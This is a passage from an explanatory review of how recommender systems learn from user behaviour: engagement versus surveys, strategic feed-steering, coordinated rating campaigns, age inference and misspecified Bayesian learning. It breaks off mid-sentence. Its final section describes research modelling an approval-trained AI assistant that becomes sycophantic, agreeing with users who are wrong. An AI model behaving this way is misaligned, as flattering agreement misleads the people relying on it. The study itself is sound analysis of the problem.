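Platforms can also score items for quality, using paid raters or software, regardless of who is watching. The benefits may take a long time to appear. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown after three months. A two-week test would have favoured the wrong policy in both cases.

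Someone still has to define quality, and users may disagree with that definition. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. They randomly assigned participants to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts, reliable news, or political posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.

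Across the five alternatives, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Hostility between supporters of opposing parties fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. But Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the measured effects might be smaller for people who mostly use their phones. Still, these results do not suggest that readers will necessarily like a feed with better social effects.

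Whether people come back (*retention*) may be better evidence of what they endorse than how long they stay. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to return, and does so only if the visit is worth the time. But retention shows only that a visit meets this minimum, not how far it exceeds it. Users will return to both the moreish feed and the richer feed, although they get a net value of 1 from the first and 9 from the second.

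Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three survey questions on a video platform in 18 countries, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions were whether a video matched the person's interests, whether it was worth their time, and whether they were likely to return for more like it. Without survey answers, the researchers' model correctly predicted 78% of the time whether someone would return the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%. The other two answers made no significant difference.

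In a 14-day test, ranking videos partly by predicted intention to return increased sessions per user by only 0.03%, though "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that such short tests cannot establish long-term value. Their comparison of survey questions also shows that a platform that judged questions only by how well they predict next-day return would drop the question of whether the video was worth the time, which is the one closest to what the reflective self cares about.

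### Controls that users set themselves

Platforms added many explicit controls in 2025 and 2026. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a panel called Your Algorithm, which lists the topics that shape a person's recommendations and lets them type in topics they want more or less of. The panel started with Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025 and covered all of Instagram's main feeds worldwide in English by June 2026. Meta's *User Control*, a list updated in March 2026, also includes "interested" and "not interested" buttons, chronological feeds, custom feeds on Threads, and a 30-day pause on suggested posts.

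TikTok's undated leaflet *Control your scroll* describes topic settings, keyword filters and a way to refresh the feed. eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* (2025) reports that the company added a setting for AI-generated videos in November 2025. YouTube went further in May 2026, when it began letting users in the United States create a feed from a written request, according to Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026).

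Such a feed should let someone watch wedding videos for one evening without consequences. However, YouTube says on its help page that videos watched in the feed enter the user's ordinary watch history and may influence their main recommendations. Users who know this still have a reason to watch strategically.

Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that at most a few percent of their users use such controls, not counting the choice of whom to follow. Defaults have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on their posts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left it hidden when that was the default. One platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold through measures such as prompts and more visible buttons. Workshop participants hoped that AI assistants would make controls easier to use, but doubted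 that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

The few who do use controls provide useful information. When Facebook included dismissed posts in a prediction of what people would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. But some people use controls strategically, reporting or blocking posts so that fewer people see them, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

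### The case for behaviour

Defenders of engagement data can point out that platforms have tried asking people what they like. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, summarise the usual argument for behavioural data: it is much more plentiful than ratings, it doesn't depend on what three stars means to different people, and it shows what people do rather than what they say. Around 2012, YouTube shifted its emphasis from clicks to watch time, partly because misleading thumbnails attracted clicks to videos that people soon abandoned. Longer viewing also creates more room for advertising, and Gamba and colleagues note that both motives may have played a part.

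Watch time also takes more effort to fake than a survey answer. Pretending to like a 20-minute video means playing it for 20 minutes, whereas a false rating takes one tap. But that effort protects the learner only against pretence. A person may give up sleep to watch until one in the morning when they would rather have gone to bed.

More data does not help if it over-represents one kind of behaviour. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system trained to predict behaviour will learn mostly about those reactions. The argument is theoretical, but it explains how a recommender could become very accurate at predicting behaviour without learning more about what people endorse.

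Surveys have serious weaknesses of their own. Most people never answer a survey about most items, so platforms have to predict the missing answers. One platform at the workshop said that its predictions typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2. On five-point scales, people tend to choose 4 or 5. People often answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world, so a platform can search for a question that gets the answer it wants. Respondents can also misreport to look good or, if they learn that their answers affect their feeds, to steer what they see, as some users already do with likes.

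Stated wishes may also be a poor guide to what will satisfy people. The participants who specified their own feeds manually were no happier with them than with the baseline. Someone may ask for more foreign news because they want to be someone who reads it, then find the new feed tiresome. In such cases, it is hard to say whether the request or the behaviour is the better evidence.

But a platform can find out whether its engagement data are misleading without a survey answer for every item. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing session length with how satisfied people are afterwards. In the earlier example, sessions averaged nine items on both the moreish and richer feeds. Net value rises by one point with every extra item on the richer feed, but averages 1 on the moreish feed however long the session lasts. A modest random survey could reveal this difference, and respondents would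 have little reason to misreport because the platform would use their answers to judge the feed as a whole.

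## How much users act strategically

The four views disagree partly because nobody is sure how often users behave strategically. The less often they do, the stronger the case for treating their behaviour as sincere. Only the case against engagement data does not depend on how common strategic behaviour is.

The Google researchers expected strategic behaviour by users to be limited, but they had not measured it. The Kenyan participants clearly changed their phone use, but they did so for money. A listener who acts strategically to shape a feed gains only better songs, so the Kenyan results may be weak evidence about music services.

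### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues built their own music player to test whether people would change their behaviour to get better songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme results. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip, restart or scroll through songs. The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196, regardless of what participants did, so any differences between groups had to come from what people believed about the algorithm.

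Cen and colleagues randomised two of those beliefs. They told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and then recommend songs to them, and the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes. In the first session, everyone used the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and gave a third no information.

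A sincere listener would ignore all of this and react only to the songs. The actual participants did not:

| | Likes and dislikes | Skips within 5 seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing that likes matter | +2.9 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Hearing that listening time matters | −3.0 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Expecting recommendations | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

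The first two rows compare people with the group that got no information, and the third compares them with people who expected no recommendations. On average, people who were told that likes matter rated 11.7 songs, those told that listening time matters rated 6.4, and the group that got no information rated roughly nine. Cen and colleagues infer that people already believe music services learn from likes, and that they give fewer likes when told the algorithm uses something else.

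The effects on listening time were weaker. Someone who knows that listening time affects their recommendations should stay longer on songs they want more of and leave the others sooner, so their listening times should vary more. Listening times did vary more in the group told about listening time and less in the group told about likes, but neither change was statistically significant (*p* = .06 for both). People who expected recommendations spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to give feedback on more songs.

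People who skip quickly hear more songs in a five-minute session, so they have more chances to rate one. Cen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the share of songs rated instead of the number, and reached the same conclusions.

### Whether participants wanted better recommendations

If people change their behaviour to get better recommendations, knowing what the algorithm tracks should affect behaviour most among those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no significant evidence of this. They suggest that participants who expected recommendations relied on past experience and gave more likes regardless of the instructions. That may explain why the promise of recommendations had the same effect in every group, but not why people who expected no recommendations still responded to information about the algorithm. They may have been acting out of habit, because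 they steer their feeds every day, or trying to oblige the researchers. Each of the six combinations of conditions had only about 110 people, so the experiment could also have missed a modest interaction.

Participants in experiments sometimes try to do what they think the researchers want, so they may take a notice that the algorithm uses likes as a request for likes. Cen and colleagues respond that the promise of recommendations did not reveal which actions counted, yet it increased even clicks that no instruction had mentioned. Each participant also saw only one version of the study's purpose, so they could not easily guess what the researchers were comparing. This is a good answer, but people who expect to judge an algorithm's recommendations later may simply take the task more seriously.

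Cen and colleagues also point out that participants who were told about listening time gave fewer likes, although their instructions never mentioned likes. This evidence is less convincing, because a participant who wanted to oblige the researchers could also work out that if listening time matters more, likes presumably matter less.

The researchers expected younger people to respond more strongly, but found little evidence that they did. When promised recommendations, people over 35 gave 4.4 extra likes and dislikes and younger people gave 2.7, but the difference was not significant. Younger people steered more by skipping, making 5.6 extra fast skips compared with 1.3 for the older group. Regular users of music services gave 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for occasional users. This fits the idea that people do more when they have more to gain, though regular users may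 also just have more practice.

### What people report about themselves

After the listening sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in everyday life. They had ChatGPT sort the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classed 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the ChatGPT sessions, so it depends heavily on how ChatGPT happened to sort the answers. The question also gave examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up just to get similar ones, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

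Haupt and colleagues surveyed American TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023. Of the 100 who gave complete answers, nearly 60% said they did things to influence their feeds. About 21% made sure to watch the kind of video they wanted more of, and 17% used explicit feedback such as likes and follows. One respondent went to the effort of faking watch time, by watching even uninteresting videos in the "correct" categories to the end and skipping anything in the "wrong" ones.

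Much of this curation may still be truthful. A person who loves cooking videos and makes a point of liking them gives TikTok accurate information. Haupt and colleagues also asked whether people would act differently if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing, a question that comes closer to the definition of sincere behaviour. Only 28 of the 100 said yes. Ten would watch things they currently avoid being associated with, nine would watch things that would otherwise clog their feeds, and nine would explore more. Another 59 said they would change nothing, 14 of them because their videos would become less personalised. By this measure, the share of people whose viewing is distorted is about half the share who curate.

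The survey also suggests that people distort their behaviour in similar ways. Haupt and colleagues asked which videos respondents would watch to get more sports or less make-up content, and most chose the same ones. More than half explained their choices in terms of what men and women traditionally watch. When people share a theory of the algorithm, their false signals bias the data in one direction, and the learner may mistake that bias for a real connection between, say, sports and beard-trimming videos. Many of the false signals would cancel out in a large dataset if everyone had a different theory.

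A platform can't work out from either survey how many of its own users are strategic. With 100 respondents, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way, and these respondents were older than typical TikTok users. People may also steer their feeds without noticing, or claim more control over them than they have.

### Steering other people's feeds

Some users try to influence what other people see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to recommender systems, cites research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared their videos partly to counter what they saw as suppression of marginalised groups. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata report that 32 of the 100 people they surveyed had engaged with or avoided content to affect others' feeds.

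One person's ratings rarely have much effect on a recommender, but a coordinated group can exploit how it learns. The recommender in Fedorova and colleagues' model drops the weaker patterns of taste in everyone's ratings, because learning them would take too much data. A pattern's strength (its singular value, in linear algebra) grows with the number of people who share the taste and with how highly they rate the items.

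Suppose that 100 mainstream readers rate a popular novel 5 and a niche novel 0, while four niche readers do the reverse. The strengths of the two patterns are √(100 × 5²) = 50 and √(4 × 5²) = 10. A recommender that drops every pattern weaker than 20 learns nothing about the niche readers and offers them the popular novel. Then some of the mainstream readers agree to rate the niche novel 4:

| Mainstream readers taking part | Strength of the weaker pattern | What niche readers get |
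|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | Popular novel |
| 20 | 18.6 | Popular novel |
| 40 | 20.8 | Niche novel |
| 100 | 7.8 | Popular novel |

With 40 participants, the recommender keeps both patterns and still recommends the popular novel to the participants, because they rate it higher. If they rated the niche novel 6, the recommender would start recommending that to them as well, so Fedorova and colleagues require the false rating to stay below what participants give their own favourites. The campaign also fails if all 100 join, because nearly everyone who likes one novel then appears to like the other, and the recommender treats the two as a single taste.

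The learner can gain from such a campaign even though the participants may see it as a protest. If its goal is for people to like what they get, it does better because four more readers now do. If its goal is engagement, it gains from the 40 extra ratings whether or not anyone's recommendations improve. A learner that used the same data to sell advertising might lose, because the data would list 40 people as fans of a book they don't care about.

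Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a website where people list and review books. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 users to predict which two of four young-adult books a reader would choose. For ten little-read authors, the model picked the author's book only 7–58% of the time for readers who had chosen it. The researchers then altered the training data as if 80% of the readers of popular books had each added one of the ten books to their shelves and interacted with some of the authors' older work. After this change, the model picked the right book at least 90% of the time for every author, and its overall accuracy barely fell.

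These rates are based on only 10 to 26 readers per author. The researchers did not test a smaller campaign, and a real one would be unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers. The simulation shows that coordinated behaviour can change a modern recommender, but not how many people it would take.

### A campaign that retrained a live recommender

A brief change in behaviour can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform's week-long campaign to get people to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a random group of users more videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. During the campaign, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks afterward.

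Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. When these users watched the reminders, the recommender detected their interest and kept showing them related videos. Nothing suggests that these users were trying to influence the recommender. But if a week of ordinary viewing can change a feed for several more weeks, people who want to steer their feeds have a realistic chance of succeeding.

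The experiment also shows why strategic behaviour is hard to detect on a live platform. The campaign changed the videos, the users' responses changed the recommender, and the recommender changed the videos again. A platform that only compared clicks before and after the campaign could not tell whether they changed because people's tastes had changed, because people were shown different videos, or because people had a new reason to click.

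### Services that infer age from behaviour

Users have a stronger motive to act strategically when a service restricts what they can do. Some services now infer from behaviour whether a user is a minor, and some minors would prefer to pass as adults. ChatGPT's system bases its estimate on how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, and the age they have stated, according to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*. If it estimates that someone is under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play.

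ChatGPT's age-prediction system can mistake adults for minors and minors for adults, but these errors are not equally visible. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults whom the system had put in teen mode. Such complaints do not give an error rate, since people classified correctly have no reason to complain. OpenAI's *our approach to age prediction* explains that these adults can restore full access by confirming their age with a selfie. This check works like education in Spence's model of the labour market, because adults can pass it easily and minors find it harder.

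A minor whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to report the mistake. OpenAI says it uses what it learns from deployment to improve the model. If a service learned mainly from appeals, it would get better at recognising adults but would learn almost nothing about the minors it had missed. To measure both kinds of error, it would need to check the ages of a random sample of accounts, including those it had classified as adult.

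Australia has published some official figures on age checks in general. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator surveyed children and parents before the rule took effect and about three months afterwards. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Children who still had accounts gave these reasons, which overlap:

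| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| Their account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform had wrongly estimated their age | 18.2% |

The 18.2% covers only children who kept their accounts, depends on their own reports, and could include any method of estimation, so it is not an error rate for behavioural inference. The regulator considers facial estimation effective for people well above or below the age limit, but notes higher error rates near 16, according to Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety*. Behavioural inference probably has a similar weakness, because people of 15 and 16 tend to use their phones in much the same way.

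eSafety found that other ways of getting round the rule were less common, and suggests that children had little need for them while platforms made it so easy to keep an account. This is a useful warning about any estimate of strategic behaviour. People don't bother to mislead a rule that hardly affects them, so a low figure under lax checks does not predict what they will do under strict ones. An age model that is accurate in testing may similarly become less accurate once users know that it decides what they can see.

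### Frequency, size and direction

Strategic behaviour does not seem to be rare among the people studied. But the surveys measure how many people act strategically, while a learner's errors depend on how many of its data points are misleading. Someone who steers a feed once a week and otherwise clicks sincerely counts as strategic in a survey but may distort the data very little. The music experiment does not show how many people were strategic, because an average of 3.6 extra likes and dislikes could mean that everyone gave three or four more, or that a third of people gave eleven more. Cen and colleagues found that the effects were not confined to the most active participants, which makes it unlikely that a tiny group caused them.

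The gap between 11.7 and 6.4 is large for such a small change in wording. A similar notice would probably have less effect on a real service, because participants had just read what the algorithm tracks and had only five minutes to act on it. Real users have to guess, and they get tired or forget. But they also have years to learn what works, and they will keep using the same feed. A short experiment with random songs can't show which of these differences matters more.

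There is least evidence on whether strategic feedback makes a service's inferences more or less accurate. Participants gave more feedback when they expected to benefit from it, but Cen and colleagues did not measure how much of that feedback was false. If most of it was honest, the music service would know its listeners better. It could still draw the wrong conclusions when comparing groups. All participants got songs from the same random pool, yet one group rated 80% more of them than another. If a service saw such an increase after changing a notice in its app, it might think it had found more engaging songs.

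This suggests that a naive learner is safer ranking songs for one listener under an established algorithm, where extra likes mostly give it more information, than comparing listeners or testing a new algorithm.

### A better test on a live platform

Cen and colleagues call for field experiments, and the automatic incognito mode that Haupt and colleagues proposed as a remedy could also be used to measure strategic behaviour. A video platform could select users at random and, for some months, ignore their reactions to certain kinds of video when choosing what to recommend to them later. It would tell half of these users that it was doing this and send the other half an unrelated notice. Both halves would get recommendations from the same rule, so they would differ mainly in whether they thought their reactions counted.

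Suppose that people who know about the change finish 50% of the celebrity gossip videos they see, and people who don't know finish 40%. The gap of ten percentage points is an estimate of how much viewers normally avoid gossip to protect their feeds. The platform should compare different kinds of video separately, because some people avoid gossip while others sit through dull documentaries to get more of them, and the two effects could cancel out in an overall average.

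The platform could also test whether strategic behaviour misleads it by asking both groups how much they enjoyed a random selection of videos. If likes match these answers better among people who know that their likes don't count, strategic behaviour normally makes likes less accurate. If they match worse, users' efforts to steer their feeds were giving the platform useful information, and discouraging those efforts would be a mistake.

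The platform would have to keep its promise after the trial too, and leave the data out of the models it uses for everyone else. Otherwise the experiment could change feeds for weeks, as the sleep campaign did. Some users will not believe the notice at first and will keep protecting their feeds. A trial of several months would give them time to notice that watching one gossip video no longer leads to ten more.

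## What a learner with the wrong models comes to believe

A field trial can measure how much users adjust their behaviour. A platform's eventual beliefs about them also depend on which user models it considers.

### When the data are fixed

The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what happens to a learner that has only wrong models, updates by Bayes' rule and cannot influence its data. Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, summarise his result: beliefs concentrate on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For a list of possible outcomes, this is

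KL divergence = sum over outcomes of (true probability) × ln(true probability / model's probability)

It is zero if the model is exactly right, and infinite if the model gives a probability of zero to something that does happen.

Suppose a coin comes up heads 70% of the time, and the learner considers only two models, one with a 50% chance of heads and one with 90%:

50% model: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08

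90% model: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.15

Both models are wrong by 20 percentage points, but the 90% model has the larger divergence because tails come up three times as often as it predicts. A learner that starts with even odds and sees 70 heads in 100 tosses will favour the 50% model by about 1,260 to 1. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds are about 10³¹ to 1.

The learner is now practically certain that the coin is fair, but it has only found that "fair" fits better than the one alternative it considered. It could still discover the mistake by testing "fair" against the data rather than against the other model, since a fair coin would hardly ever give 700 heads.

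### When actions shape the data

Berk's result assumes that the data would be the same whatever the learner concluded. A platform that decides someone likes horror will show more horror, and then get most of its evidence from reactions to horror. The best-fitting model therefore depends on what the platform shows, which depends on the model it favours.

Economists use the idea of a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* to describe where this process can come to rest. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, give two conditions, which amount to the following for a single learner:

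1. The learner's actions are optimal given its beliefs.
2. Its beliefs put all their weight on the models with the lowest KL divergence, averaged over the situations that its own actions produce.

One example is a worker who does not realise that she is more likely to lose her job when new jobs are also hard to find. She does much of her searching in bad times, concludes that offers are rarer than they are, and accepts wages that are too low. Her beliefs fit her experience as well as her model allows, and her choices make sense given those beliefs.

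The second condition does not restrict what the learner believes about actions it never takes. Spence's employer, for example, never met anyone above the threshold because it was too high, and so could believe almost anything about such people. The definition also does not guarantee that a learner will reach an equilibrium, or determine which one it will reach if there are several.

### Locked in or forever switching

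Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what happens to a learner that has two models and uses *Thompson sampling*. Before each action, the learner picks a model at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs, and acts as if that model were true. This makes it try different actions while it is unsure.

One of their applications is a shop learning about demand. The shop is wrong about how strongly customers react to prices, and is unsure only whether demand is generally high or low. The figures below come from putting illustrative numbers into their model. In both shops, the best price is $6 if demand is high and $4 if it is low.

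| | Price | Actual average sales | Sales if demand is high, by the shop's model | Sales if demand is low, by the shop's model | Best price under the closer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A underestimates price sensitivity | $6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | $4 |
| | $4 | 7 | 8 | 4 | $6 |
| Shop B overestimates it | $6 | 9 | 12 | 4 | $6 |
| | $4 | 11 | 16 | 8 | $4 |

Shop A never settles on a price. When it charges $6, its sales are closer to the low-demand prediction, which makes $4 look better. When it charges $4, its sales are closer to the high-demand prediction, so it moves back towards $6. Dai and colleagues prove that such a learner's beliefs keep fluctuating however much data it collects. The shop might reasonably think that demand keeps changing, although demand is constant.

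Shop B has the opposite problem, because each price produces sales that seem to justify it. The shop will eventually settle on either $4 or $6, and both outcomes are Berk-Nash equilibria. Which price it settles on depends on chance and on its initial beliefs. The shop earns $54 a day at $6 and $44 at $4, so a few unlucky days at the start could cost it $10 a day from then on.

If one model fits better at both prices, the learner settles on it. If both models recommend the same price, the learner always charges that price, so its actions no longer affect the data and Berk's original result applies.

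Dai and colleagues expect the same broad patterns under other rules that keep trying both actions, but their complete classification covers only two models and two actions. They find that permanent mixing among all the models becomes harder to sustain as the number of models grows. They also point out that the same mistake about price sensitivity leads to one stable belief if the shop considers a continuous range of demand levels and always charges the price that currently seems best. Shop A therefore keeps switching partly because its models are so coarse. Customers in this model do not game the prices, so the problem comes entirely from the learner.

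### A fixed mistake about ability

Echenique and Li add people who choose their behaviour partly to influence what others infer. In one of their examples, a school tests a student, and employers use the results to judge the student's ability. More careful testing makes results less noisy, so employers give them more weight and the student has more reason to study.

The school and employers have a fixed, wrong belief about the student's ability. What they learn from results is the student's aptitude for studying, meaning how much each unit of effort adds. The following version uses their simplest formulas. Let *h* be the care taken in testing, from 0 to 1, and let the true aptitude be 1. If the school believes the aptitude is *b*, it chooses

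*h* = *b*²/2

The student's effort is *h*, which adds *h* to the average result. The school thinks each unit of effort adds *b*, so it expects the student to choose effort *hb* and the average result to rise by *hb*².

Suppose everyone overestimates the student's ability by 0.08. Results are then lower than expected, and the school blames aptitude. For its beliefs to fit the average result, it needs

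0.08 + *hb*² = *h*

This has two solutions, *b* ≈ 0.89 and *b* ≈ 0.45. At the higher one, the error is modest and testing drops only from 0.5 to 0.4. The lower one is a tipping point. A school whose belief starts below it tests so little that the student hardly studies. Because studying then adds so little, only an even lower aptitude can explain the same shortfall of 0.08, so the school tests even less. Its belief then tends to fall to the lowest aptitude it considers possible.

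Underestimating ability by 0.08 has a much smaller effect. The school credits the surprisingly good results to aptitude and tests more carefully, so the student works harder. Because studying now adds more, a smaller error about aptitude is enough to explain those results. The only equilibrium has *b* at about 1.07 and *h* at 0.57.

Echenique and Li prove that this difference between overestimating and underestimating holds under broader assumptions, though overestimating does not always produce several equilibria. They also show that learning over time leads only to stable equilibria, so beliefs would not settle at the tipping point. Their result depends on the school and employers never revising their belief about ability. In the equilibrium at 0.89, they have no obvious reason to revise it, because their beliefs predict the average result perfectly.

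### Eliminating models one at a time

With many models, it can be hard to find every equilibrium and check which ones a learner could reach. The economists Frick, Iijima and Ishii developed a method that narrows down the possibilities, and Cen and colleagues use it in their 2023 model of a user and a platform.

The method looks for a *globally stable set*. This is a set of models on which the learner will eventually put all its weight, whatever its initial beliefs, as long as every model starts with some weight. The full hypothesis class always qualifies, so the aim is to find a smaller set:

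1. List all the beliefs the learner could hold over the models that remain. Each belief leads to certain recommendations, and so to certain data.
2. Remove a model if some other model has a lower KL divergence under every one of those beliefs.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

Repeating the elimination matters because removing a model also removes the recommendations that only that model would have led to. The next round can then remove any model that fitted best only under those recommendations.

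The remaining models form a globally stable set. If only one remains, the learner becomes certain of it, and this outcome is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If several remain, the method does not show which one the learner will favour or whether the learner will ever settle. In the pricing example, the method removes neither demand model for either shop, because neither model fits better at both prices. It therefore cannot distinguish the shop that settles from the one that keeps switching.

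### Ten films

The method gives a clear answer for the platform with three user models, in which people watch only horror, only comedy or anything. Suppose the platform has five horror films and five comedies, and a viewer likes four of the horror films and one of the comedies. Under each model, people click on 80% of the films of any type they watch and never click on other types. The platform recommends a random film one time in 50 and otherwise chooses based on its current beliefs.

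| | Viewer clicks sincerely | Viewer avoids the comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Films the viewer clicks on | 4 horror, 1 comedy | 4 horror |
| Model the platform settles on | Clicks on anything | Horror only |
| Share of horror in the feed | 50% | 99% |
| Click rate the platform expects | 80% | 79% |
| Actual click rate | 50% | 79% |

For the sincere viewer, the horror-only and comedy-only models both have infinite KL divergence, because each gives zero probability to some of the viewer's clicks. The learner is left with the "clicks on anything" model, although it poorly describes someone who ignores half the films.

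If the viewer never clicks on a comedy, the learner never rules out the horror-only model. That model gives an ignored comedy a probability of 1, while the "clicks on anything" model gives it 0.2, so each ignored comedy multiplies the odds in favour of the horror-only model by five. Ten of them multiply the odds by nearly ten million. Horror films don't change the odds, because the two models make identical predictions about them.

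The viewer has a reason to do this only because the platform's categories do not match their tastes. If they liked no comedies, sincere clicks would already lead to the horror feed. If they liked the same share of both types, neither feed would be better than an even mix.

The two expected click rates in the table are perhaps the most worrying part. With a sincere viewer, the platform expects 80% and gets 50%, so it can tell that something is wrong with its models. With a strategic viewer, its forecast is exactly right, even though it wrongly believes this person never wants a comedy. Checking the model against the data would have exposed the mistake about the coin, but checking the overall click rate would not expose this one.

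### When strategy helps both sides

Suppose that the platform gains 1 from every click, while the viewer gains 1 from clicking on a film they like and loses 1 from clicking on one they dislike. Cen and colleagues prove that the platform then never does worse with a strategic viewer than with a sincere one. The argument is short:

clicks from a strategic viewer ≥ strategic viewer's payoff ≥ sincere viewer's payoff = clicks from a sincere viewer

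A viewer's payoff cannot exceed their number of clicks, because each click is worth at most 1 to them. A strategic viewer could always choose to be sincere, so their payoff is at least as high as a sincere viewer's. A sincere viewer clicks only on films they like, so their payoff equals their number of clicks.

Cen and colleagues extend this to other cases where the two sides' interests are similar enough. They describe strategic behaviour there as a form of coordination, because the viewer works around the platform's crude models to get a feed that suits both. The argument does not apply to the shop that charges rich customers more.

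The user in this model knows the platform's rule and plans for the worst case when the platform could end up with any of several beliefs. They care only about the feed they eventually get, however long it takes, so a platform that waited a month before using new clicks would not discourage them from behaving strategically, though real users are less patient.

### Predicting the effect of a new algorithm

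The false belief about comedies matters if the platform considers showing all ten films equally often, whatever people click on. The horror-only model predicts clicks on 80% of the horror films and none of the comedies, for an overall rate of 40%. But the viewer could then click on the comedy they like without getting more of the other comedies, so the actual rate would be 50%.

In one case from Cen and colleagues, the platform gets even the direction of the change wrong. In a version with eight films, the viewer likes three of four horror films and two of four comedies. They avoid comedies, and the click rate is about 75%. The platform then considers demoting content it regards as toxic, including the three horror films the viewer likes and the two comedies they dislike. It predicts slightly fewer clicks. In fact, the viewer would start to ignore horror and click on the two comedies they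 like. These would soon fill most of the feed, and the click rate would approach 100%.

More detailed models would not necessarily prevent such mistakes, even when the new algorithm is almost identical to the current one. Cen and colleagues prove this for a hypothesis class that contains every combination of click probabilities for every item, up to a small rounding error. With this class, the platform can learn almost exactly how the viewer reacts to each film, but only under the current algorithm.

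A small change to the algorithm can cause a large change in the user's strategy. For example, a viewer might be equally happy with a feed where they click on nearly everything and one where they click on hardly anything. An adjustment that makes one feed slightly better could move the viewer from one to the other, and the platform's click rate would change sharply.

The proof constructs a strange user, who wants the platform's payoff to be either very high or very low. The proof shows that a detailed hypothesis class cannot guarantee good predictions, but it doesn't show that large errors are common. The examples with eight and ten films assume only ordinary tastes and coarse categories, so they are probably a better guide to what goes wrong in practice.

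### When an extra model does harm

Adding a user model can even lower the platform's payoff. Cen and colleagues explain that users may rely on the platform misreading them in a particular way, and a better-fitting model can stop it from misreading them that way.

Suppose a viewer likes three of the five horror films and one of the five comedies. As before, they avoid comedies to get a horror feed, and they click on 60% of the films in it. This time, the horror-only model assumes that horror fans click on 99.95% of horror films. The model fits this viewer badly, but better than the alternatives do.

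The platform then adds a model of someone who clicks on any film half the time. This fits the viewer much better than the horror-only model, under which ignoring a horror film is almost impossible. But under the new model, all ten films are equally likely to get a click, so the platform goes back to an even mix.

To look like a horror fan again, the viewer would have to click on at least 82% of the horror films they see, including many they dislike. Even with a feed of nothing but horror, their payoff would then be at most 0.38 per film. Clicking sincerely on the even mix gives them 0.40, so they do that. The platform's click rate falls from 60% to 40% because the platform added a model that described its data better.

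Cen and colleagues also prove a general version for settings in which extra models would never hurt if users kept behaving as before. Like their other result, it shows that harm can happen, not that it is likely. But it means a platform can't tell from past data whether a larger hypothesis class is an improvement, and has to see how people behave once the new models are in use.

### An assistant that confuses agreement with honesty

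In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Berk-Nash equilibrium to AI systems that learn from approval. They focus on *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. The people giving feedback in this model are not strategic. They approve of agreement with a fixed probability *p_S* and of honest correction with a fixed probability *p_H*.

The assistant wants approval but has a poor model of how to get it. It assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability *θ*, honesty must win approval with probability 1 − *θ*. It cannot represent people who usually approve of both, or of neither. If it agrees with users in a share *s* of its answers, the value of *θ* with the lowest KL divergence is

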